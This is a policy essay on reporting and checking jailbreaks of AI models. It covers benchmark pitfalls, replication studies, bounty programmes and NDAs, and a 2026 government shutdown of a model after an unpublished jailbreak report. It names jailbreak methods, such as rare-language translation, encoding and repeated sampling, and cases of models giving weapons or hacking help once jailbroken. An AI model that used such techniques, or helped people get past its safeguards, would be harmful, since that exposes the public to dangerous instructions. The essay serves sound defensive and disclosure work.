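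If some attackers do wait, a lack of visible attacks is weak evidence that few of them know a jailbreak. The 2 attackers in the illustrative sum might do no harm for a year and then do a great deal when a stronger model came out. Publication could stop them by forcing a fix, but it would give everyone else the jailbreak first. A private fix would stop them just as well if it blocked the whole class of technique on every vulnerable model. Developers therefore have good reason to finish the fix before they release a more capable model, even if nobody seems to be using the jailbreak on the current one.

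## Can a jailbreak claim be checked without spreading the jailbreak?

Every argument for an embargo or an urgent fix depends on the jailbreak working about as well as its finder says, and many jailbreaks don't. To check a claim, someone else has to repeat the test, which usually means giving them the prompts. A developer or a government institute can check whether a jailbreak is real, and whether it still works, without showing it to many more people. Checking how much damage it could do is much harder, because somebody has to look at the dangerous answers.

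### Why success rates are hard to compare

Researchers usually report a success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak worked. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most researchers use an automated judge, which can be anything from a list of refusal phrases to another AI model. The choice of judge can greatly change the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight types of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests each time. One type translated the requests into less widely used languages. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, according to an AI model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read one model's 50 answers to the translated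 requests, they found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

The number of attempts matters too. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* is 1%, this is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. They found that the new method had 392 chances to get a harmful answer to each request, while the older one had a single chance. They compare this to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old drug by how many survive three. They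 also asked an older Llama model each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times without a jailbreak, and got at least one "successful" answer to 83% of the questions. Another team had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same questions. Some of the questions were barely harmful, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer than the other. Suppose that half of each model's answers are harmful and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On model A, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. On model B, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%.

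Models also change. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, chose ten models for a jailbreak test in 2026 and soon lost two because the service hosting them changed what it offered. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) write that they could not reproduce some published success rates. They think this is partly because newer models resist older attacks and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as success. A failed replication therefore doesn't prove that the original finder was wrong.

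### Retests of published jailbreaks

The best-known failed replication tested a 2023 claim that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper had shown the start of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues reported the retest in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024). GPT-4's full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and those about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

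The same team then built a better test, described in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Its judge gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. The team tried 37 jailbreaks on three models with 313 forbidden questions. Most of the jailbreaks scored well below their published success rates, but a few worked very well. The models were still easy to jailbreak, since an attacker who tried all 37 on each question and kept the best answer would have got a nearly perfect score almost every time.

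In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and run them under the original conditions. On average, the success rates differed from the published ones by only 0.26 percentage points, although individual results were up to 16 points lower or 20 points higher. The agents got a second try whenever a rebuilt jailbreak fell more than 10 points short, which made a close match more likely. Even so, the result suggests that most researchers reported their numbers honestly. This is compatible with the findings of Souly and colleagues, who used a stricter definition of success, while Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own. A success rate can therefore be reproducible but still be a poor measure of how dangerous a jailbreak is.

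The agents rebuilt eight of the jailbreaks from the text of the paper, without the original code. Some jailbreaks can therefore be replicated even if the code is withheld, but withholding it may not stop others from rebuilding them too.

### What can a jailbroken model still do?

Souly and colleagues also noticed that the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make models less competent. It is difficult to measure this with real weapons questions, because few people can tell whether an answer is right and those who can shouldn't publish it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round the problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Llama models to turn down questions on maths or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's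 normal accuracy that it loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The worst jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, and the tax was no smaller for larger models. Training a model to refuse maths is artificial, so the team also reworded maths problems to be about bombs and drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them without special training. Some jailbreaks got answers to over 99% of these problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

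In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the strongest models lose little of their capability when jailbroken. Developers had previously had some reason to hope for a larger loss. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The most worrying jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and got 92–100% of a separate set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less useful.

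The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. Many of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks disguise requests by encoding them, and a weak model may fail to decode the request. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama, all from 2024, and even the largest may not have been capable enough to show the trend.

The jailbreaks and the scoring were different too. In 2025 the largest losses came from techniques that used a second AI model to rewrite the question. Rewriting a maths problem can easily drop a detail the answer depends on. The Anthropic team used fixed templates that kept the question intact. It also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and reported the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. All its questions were multiple choice, so an impaired model could still guess some correctly.

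Some results were better for defenders. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions that needed only recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task that Opus 4.6 had to carry out itself, they reduced performance by 40% on average. Making a weapon is more like the longer task than like a quiz. But the finding that stronger models lose less performance will probably extend to long tasks eventually, and a developer that relied on the 40% drop would be assuming that its next model won't improve.

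### The MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, MLCommons published a much larger comparison. Maple and colleagues took 264 harmful requests in 11 categories and put each to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then through 12 known jailbreaks. They reported results for 11 of the jailbreaks because their judge could not handle the other. The share of unsafe answers rose by only 7.57 percentage points overall, from 11.08% to 18.65%, but for requests about weapons capable of mass casualties it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%.

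The increase varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points among the three smaller ones, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers when jailbroken than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these three recognised the jailbreaks and refused, whether they failed to understand the disguised requests, or whether the judge failed to understand their answers.

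They deserve credit for publishing their judge's error rates. On 859 answers that people had also labelled, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every one were harmless, and it flagged half that. The labelled answers probably included more hard cases and fewer plain refusals. Nobody can therefore use the error rates to correct the results, and a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

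The benchmark and the Anthropic study measure different things, so their results don't conflict. MLCommons counted how often a jailbreak gets an unsafe answer. Zhu and colleagues measured how good the answers are once a jailbreak has worked. Most of their 28 jailbreaks could no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers. An attacker needs a jailbreak that both works and produces good answers, so a developer needs the finder to report on both.

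### Is another jailbreak worth testing?

Some researchers think the field has too many of these results. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post from April 2025, complains that academics have turned jailbreaking into a competition for slightly higher success rates. It says that a typical paper takes a technique everyone knows a model is vulnerable to and shows that a variation works 5% better. The post singles out new fictional scenarios for role-play as the most common example. It compares jailbreaks with buffer overflows, a classic software flaw. After the first famous article on exploiting them, the valuable work found fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw or new defences against it, and researchers didn't write hundreds of papers repeating the same attack. By this standard, a jailbreak paper is worth writing if it reveals a kind of weakness that nobody knew about, and by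 default researchers should work on something else.

This argument is convincing for papers. Other researchers learn almost nothing from a routine variation, but attackers can use it as readily as an original discovery, so publishing it risks harm for hardly any benefit.

It is less convincing about testing. A scientifically dull jailbreak may still work on a product that millions of people use, and the product's developer will want to know. Chouldechova and colleagues have doubts about success rates, but they point out that one example is enough to prove that a model can misbehave. The MLCommons tests used only known techniques, which still made weapons answers several times more common. Developers also change their models and classifiers, so last year's test is weak evidence about this year's product. Someone who finds a routine jailbreak should usually report it to the developer rather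 than write a paper about it.

### Repeating the attack, extending it and testing the harm

Replication can mean at least three things. The least risky is repeating the jailbreak on the same model. This shows whether the finder described the result accurately, and whether it was more than a lucky answer. One more person or team has to see the prompts, but they learn nothing the finder didn't already know.

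Trying the jailbreak on other models shows how many companies have the same problem. It also creates dangerous new knowledge, a list of the products the jailbreak works on. If the tester finds small changes that make it work on other models, the tester now has a better jailbreak than the one reported. The other companies may not know about the test.

Testing whether the model's answers would cause harm is riskier still. At the least, a specialist has to read them and say whether the instructions look right. That opinion is useful to an attacker, who may not be able to tell good instructions from bad, and correcting any mistakes makes the answers more dangerous. A fuller test means following the instructions. Testers can run malicious code on an isolated network, but nobody should make a pathogen to check a chatbot's instructions. Sometimes an expert check shows that the danger is smaller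 than feared, as it did for the botulinum toxin that turned out to be treatable.

People who demand that a jailbreak be "replicated" should therefore say what they need to know. A developer needs only the first kind of test to decide whether to start on a fix. A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs some evidence of harm, but not every answer the jailbreak can produce.

### Checking a claim while few people see it

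Harmless stand-in tasks let the most people take part. Testers use questions that are safe to answer, such as the maths questions Nikolić and colleagues used, and can publish both questions and answers. Souly and colleagues used forbidden but not very dangerous questions, which anyone with an internet connection could answer well within an hour, so publishing the answers would not create an information hazard. Stand-ins can show whether a jailbreak leaves the model competent and, if the model normally refuses the questions, whether it prevents refusals. They can't show whether the jailbreak gets past a classifier built to catch weapons requests. To test that, Zhu and colleagues had to use 25 requests that were actually harmful. They also had to assume that a jailbreak would reduce a model's performance on harmful biology about as much as on harmless biology.

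Outsiders can't train a hosted model to refuse maths. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without safeguards, so the researchers can measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's performance on real tasks. That access would itself be dangerous. A developer could instead make its classifiers block a harmless invented subject, such as the care of an imaginary animal, and invite people to get past them. A success would suggest a real weakness, and the answers would be useless to a terrorist, but the prompts might be useful if they also worked on real weapons requests.

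The developer can also repeat the test, which spreads the jailbreak least because it needs the prompts anyway. It can test old, current and unreleased versions, turn off individual safeguards to see which one failed, and check its records to confirm that the finder got the answers. Anthropic did this kind of retest in its study of 28 jailbreaks, which included submissions to its bug bounty programme (which pays people for finding weaknesses) and others from the UK and US government AI institutes. The published paper describes each jailbreak in a line or so and leaves out the full templates. The weakness of this approach is that the developer is assessing its own model. Anthropic's conclusion that jailbroken models remain highly capable is more believable because it was unwelcome to the company.

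A government institute has less reason than the developer to play down a result, and may already have specialists and secure computers. Its retest can show that someone other than the finder and the developer got the same result. This is particularly useful before a government acts on an unpublished claim, as the US government did in June 2026. But the public still has to trust a summary, and an institute that depends on developers for access may be reluctant to embarrass them. The institute also needs the version of the model that the finder used. If the developer has already changed it, a failed retest could mean either that the claim was false or that the fix worked.

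Some researchers publish everything except the prompts, which they supply on request. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small pilot with 15 conversations, followed the first part of this practice. It withheld the attack prompts but released the code, the scores and three AI judges' reasons for them, so that others could see where the judges disagreed. Readers can check the scoring this way, but not whether the attacks would work again.

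MLCommons shares its prompts, the models' answers and the scoring records only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. One of its member organisations has already reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. MLCommons also keeps the prompts secret because developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them any safer. Outside researchers who have the prompts can repeat the test with them and may find mistakes that the original team missed. They also need the model version, the settings, the judge's instructions and a count of the failed attempts, because without these they could easily get a different success rate and not know why. Apart from the risk of a leak, the main drawback is that whoever holds the prompts can refuse access to critics, so the holder should publish the number of requests refused.

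A cryptographic commitment lets a finder prove later which text they tested without showing it to anyone now. The finder puts the exact prompts in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The finder publishes only the fingerprint. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint or to make a different file that matches it. The random string stops people from guessing a short prompt and confirming the guess against the fingerprint. When the finder shows the file to an auditor, or publishes it after a fix, anyone who has the file can check that its fingerprint matches the published one.

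This proves that the file existed when the fingerprint was published and that nobody has altered it since. It can settle who found a jailbreak first, so a finder who wants credit has less reason to rush to publish. Maple and colleagues recommend timestamped submissions for similar reasons. But a fingerprint doesn't show that the jailbreak worked, or even that the file contains one. A dishonest finder could also publish fingerprints of 100 different prompts and later reveal only the one that succeeded. To prevent this, the finder should publish, before testing, the fingerprint of a single test plan that lists every prompt, the model version, the number of attempts and the rule for counting success. After the test, a second fingerprint can cover all the answers, including refusals, and the time of each. The developer can then compare those answers with its own records.

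These methods work well together, though none is enough alone for a universal jailbreak of a leading model. The finder could publish a commitment on the first day and send the prompts to the developer. The developer would confirm the result and keep a copy of the vulnerable version, on which a government institute could then repeat the test. If the jailbreak works, other developers could try it on their own models, so that no outsider has to compile a list of vulnerable products. A specialist would judge a small sample of the answers without seeing the prompts. The public would learn who had repeated the test, on which version, how often the jailbreak worked, and the specialist's overall view of the danger.

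## What can someone who finds a jailbreak do with it today?

In late 2026, few developers make it easy to report a jailbreak privately. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some biology jailbreaks, but under agreements that can require the finder to stay silent indefinitely. Anthropic also accepts cyber jailbreaks of one model under much less restrictive terms. Other companies may offer only a feedback button or an email address that nobody seems to answer.

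### The biology bounties

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biology jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The programme started with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI promised to tell participants about later changes in scope.

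To win the $25,000 prize in OpenAI's temporary *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a participant had to be the first to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. Anyone who came second might therefore earn nothing and still have to keep the finding secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that OpenAI and Anthropic grade submissions against criteria that participants cannot see.

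OpenAI pays more for the worst ordinary security flaws than the $50,000 it offers for a jailbreak. In November it raised the maximum to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That maximum is for exceptional finds, and the usual limit for a critical flaw in a core product is $30,000 before bonuses, so the jailbreak reward is not low by comparison. But it may not cover the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least $14,000, so a participant would need at least a 28% chance of winning the full reward to break even. The real cost is probably higher, because FAR.AI's definition of "universal" was looser than OpenAI's five-question test.

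Anthropic has also raised its maximum reward for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The 2025 programme gave participants early access to unreleased classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experienced testers could apply, but Anthropic kept the programme invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions quickly. That round ended in May 2025, and Anthropic moved the participants to a successor that tested Claude Opus 4. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a bounty of this kind, with an NDA, as still running in August 2026.

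They also write that someone outside the bounty programs who finds a jailbreak for these weapons has nowhere safe to report it. That seems slightly too strong, at least for 2025, when Anthropic opened a web form for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Anthropic also asked for jailbreaks that people had seen on social media. But on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, it didn't promise payment, a reply or a fix, so a finder who used the form might never learn whether anyone had read the report.

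People who want to be paid for jailbreaking can also enter contests. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Reporting a cyber jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned after its suspension, Anthropic invited security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive reports of flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It set up the channel for Fable 5 and has since released Fable 5.1, so someone who jailbreaks the newer model should ask whether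 the channel covers it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because it was under more outside pressure, not because the risk is smaller. The channel came after the US government intervened, which supports their view. A better reason may be that biology jailbreaks can produce weapon instructions that remain dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed, whereas a cyberattack often stops working once its target is patched. That is a reason to keep the harmful answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a finder can't say that the jailbreak existed once it has been fixed.

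Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives vetted security professionals looser classifiers. This helps people whose ordinary security work keeps getting blocked, but members must still follow the usage policy, so joining does not permit them to jailbreak the model. A dangerous answer obtained through the programme would be weak evidence about the safeguards that ordinary users face.

Someone with a cyber jailbreak for an OpenAI model has a harder time. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty for problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. It has good reason to exclude trivial jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model swear, because they could make serious reports harder to find. But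 a universal cyber jailbreak is serious, and its finder can only submit it and hope OpenAI makes an exception.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all excluded jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they had. These programmes are for conventional security problems, such as a flaw that lets someone into another user's account.

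Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback features inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that repairs need not take long, since a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried the feedback features. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement. They can also report content as illegal in their country, though Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither option lets them describe the jailbreak itself.

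Google may be right that a complete repair takes a long time, but a partial fix is still useful, and Google can't start on one until it knows about the jailbreak. Its argument might justify a longer embargo or a refusal to pay for every variant, but it doesn't justify having no proper way to receive a report.

SpaceXAI excludes what it calls "model issues" from its bounty and asks people to email them to its safety team. In October 2025, when the company was still xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed the team a report of a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. The screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

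The unanswered email shows that even a detailed report of a possible chemical weapon may not get a human answer, though someone at xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without writing back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may play a part. Legal scholars have warned that if a company documents a danger, people harmed by it could later use the record to prove negligence. That could be a reason not to invite reports, but it is a poor reason to ignore one that has already arrived, because the automated reply is already evidence that xAI received the warning.

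The table summarises what a finder can use at each company. The entries for the last three rely on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account.

| Developer | Biology jailbreak | Cyber jailbreak | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty, up to $50,000 | Public safety bounty, only as an exception | NDA for the biology bounty |
| Anthropic | Private bounty; open web form in 2025; email | Open, unpaid channel for Fable 5 | NDA for the biology bounty; agreed timing for cyber |
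| Google DeepMind | Feedback features in the product | Feedback features in the product | No NDA, but no private channel either |
| Meta | Excluded from its vulnerability programme | Excluded from its vulnerability programme | No jailbreak programme |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Safety email address | No jailbreak programme |

### Testing without permission

A tester usually has to ask for something forbidden to show that a safeguard has failed, and this breaks most developers' usage policies. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which could end a research project that depends on the model. A company could also sue for breach of contract. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has probably been less of a threat since the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, but the court did not decide whether breaking a written rule can ever count as unauthorised access.

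A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Anthropic offers one to anyone who follows its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but the policy doesn't cover "adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic also asks people there to email it any jailbreaks they find, so it may welcome a report without having promised to protect the person who did the testing. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 leave much the same gap in protection and give a different email address for jailbreaks. They also forbid researchers to keep any data they collect. This sensibly protects customers' records, but read literally, the rule could stop a finder from saving the model's answers as proof.

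In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The promise about accounts is necessary because a company's automated systems may ban someone long before a lawyer hears about the case. A broader plan by 34 authors, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), called for protection for independent researchers, better ways to report flaws, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the most ambitious part, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers were doing about them. This early version of the clearinghouse idea is based on the fact that models built in similar ways, or trained on similar data, often share flaws.

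A broad safe harbour could also help attackers. A would-be poisoner caught asking for weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher about to report the problem. Companies could reduce this risk by protecting only people who report promptly and stop once they have enough evidence. They could also ask testers to register first, as the bounties do, but that would leave out anyone who found a jailbreak by accident.

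### The dispute over confidentiality

Both sides want the prompts kept secret until the developer has fixed the problem. An NDA gives the company a legal remedy if a participant posts them early, which matters when the company has invited strangers to search for ways to get weapon instructions. After the fix, the NDA can still keep secret the harmful answers and any prompts that work on other models.

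The disagreement is about what else participants must keep confidential. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so a participant who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected a submission can't show anyone what the company said. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent, so a participant may have to stay silent about a jailbreak that stopped working a year ago.

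Anthropic limits how long it withholds details of flaws it finds in other people's software. It aims to share them with defenders after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for less serious ones, with exceptions for security reasons. Jailbreaks may need longer, because their fixes are often less complete. That could justify releasing the prompts later, but hardly a permanent ban on saying that a fixed jailbreak once existed.

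The agreements also leave it unclear whether a finder may warn other companies. Anthropic says in its general policies that it will never try to restrict reports about similar flaws in other organisations' products, but its bounty terms appear to restrict them, and it isn't obvious which would prevail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think NDAs should explicitly let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. The exception for developers is especially easy to defend, because a developer whose own model is vulnerable has a strong reason to keep the prompts secret.

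Strict terms may drive away the people the bounties are meant to attract. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, told Barton-Cooper and Gleave that she couldn't see why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell a company what was wrong with it. On the technology forum Hacker News, someone interested in OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few complaints don't show how many skilled testers have stayed away. But some finders already publish on X instead, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

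### Sending one report to several companies

Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to warn a dozen companies may spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). To address this, Zhu, Ghosh, Longpre and their colleagues developed FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool released in July 2026. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, then worked with 49 experts from 32 organisations to develop it. The *FLARE-AI* paper notes that organisations that receive reports rarely pass them on to others who need them.

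The finder answers a few questions about the problem, and FLARE-AI then shows only the form fields that apply. Six are compulsory, and there are up to 30 more. The tool suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report, and the finder chooses among them. It then produces a file that the recipients' software can read. But FLARE-AI is still a demonstration, and at its launch it delivered reports directly to only a few organisations, so the finder has to send the file to the rest.

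One of the connections is to the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that experts there will review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected developers if they think it is warranted. This could be very useful to someone whose emails go unanswered, because a company may find it harder to ignore an established security body than a stranger, though the center can't force the company to fix anything.

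FLARE-AI has finders state at the start whether their report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be a crime even to possess. If it does, the tool directs them to the authorities and does not accept the material. Someone reporting a weapons jailbreak should check the list of recipients, because the tool selects some in advance and they may include incident databases. A database that exists to inform the public should not receive working prompts. The finder should send most recipients only a short description of the jailbreak's effect.

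### A jailbreak that affects three companies

Suppose a doctoral student studying how chatbots handle medical questions accidentally finds a universal jailbreak. It gets dangerous biology answers from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She has not joined a bounty program or signed any agreement.

Someone who finds a jailbreak should stop testing as soon as she has enough evidence to show the problem, because more answers from the model would add danger but little proof. She needs to store the prompts securely, along with the model versions, the dates and the number of failed attempts. She can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of these records to protect her claim to the discovery.

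Her next decision is whether to try for OpenAI's $50,000. If she joins the bounty and submits the prompts, the NDA may prevent her from warning Anthropic and Google. If she warns them first, OpenAI might refuse to pay, and the other two may pay her nothing. She could ask OpenAI for written permission to warn them before she signs, but she shouldn't wait long for an answer, because someone else may find the same jailbreak. OpenAI could remove this conflict by adding a sentence to its agreement that allows such warnings.

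If she chooses to warn everyone, she should send three separate reports on the same day, each about the recipient's own model. Anthropic asks for separate reports when a flaw affects several companies, and she can email hers to the company. For OpenAI, she can use the public safety bounty and ask for an exception. Google is the hardest to reach. She can't explain the technique through the feedback button, so she should ask the CERT Coordination Center to help, directly or through FLARE-AI, and look for a personal contact on Google's safety team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to rely on such contacts.

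OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also agreed to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. The student could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to alert Google that way, but she shouldn't assume they have done so until Google confirms it.

All three companies should agree on one publication date. In *PHP2Shell*, a discussion of software flaws disclosed in October 2026, Moussouris (2026) warns that disclosures involving several parties are complicated, and expects AI to make them much more common. Suppose OpenAI fixes the jailbreak in 3 days, Anthropic in 10 and Google in 60. If OpenAI published the technique on day 3, it would put the other two companies' users at risk. With the illustrative figures used earlier, publication would give the jailbreak to 200 attackers. Even if the pressure made Google fix its model in 5 days, that would mean 1,000 attacker-days on Google's model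 alone. If only 2 attackers already knew the jailbreak, keeping it secret for the remaining 57 days until Google's fix would mean 114 attacker-days.

If her jailbreak were for cyberattacks instead, she could use Anthropic's open channel, provided it covered the model she had tested, and she would be free to tell the others. OpenAI's biology bounty would no longer apply, so she would not risk losing its $50,000 reward.

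If Google hasn't replied by the agreed date, the student still shouldn't publish the prompts. She can announce, without describing the technique, that she reported a universal jailbreak to Google on a certain day and that Google hasn't confirmed a fix. She should also tell a government testing institute, which may be able to reach someone at Google who will act.

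## What happened when a government acted on an unpublished jailbreak report?

In June 2026, Amazon told first Anthropic and then the US government that its researchers had found a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. About a day after hearing of it, US officials imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off for every user until 1 July. Nobody appears to have published Amazon's report. Details revealed by others suggest that the jailbreak was minor, and that officials could have learned most of what they needed to know from a confidential test lasting a few days.

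### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Only vetted partners got Mythos, the less restricted of the two, as with the later 5.1 versions. They used it for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

Amazon's researchers then got Fable to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the White House found out almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent he was also worried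 about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. However, Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, cite a source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security.

Senior officials met on Friday morning. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not describe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

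The order required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. As in the old disputes over cryptography talks, the rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the law with publicly available AI systems in mind.

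### Why officials acted

The government did not specify the danger in its order. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the order relied on powers to keep technology from foreign militaries and spy agencies, and that the government had still given no official explanation six days later.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the order on X. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his account, in which a partner that both sides trusted found the jailbreak, officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything. Amodei told officials that they were overestimating the danger, and they may have taken this as a refusal.

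Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They singled out Anthropic because they thought no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. The order didn't cover any OpenAI model, although the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal cyber jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring and The Decoder had reported that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in cyberattack tests.

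The administration also had older worries. Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, though it withdrew access when officials asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Amazon's report may therefore have been only the last of several reasons for the order.

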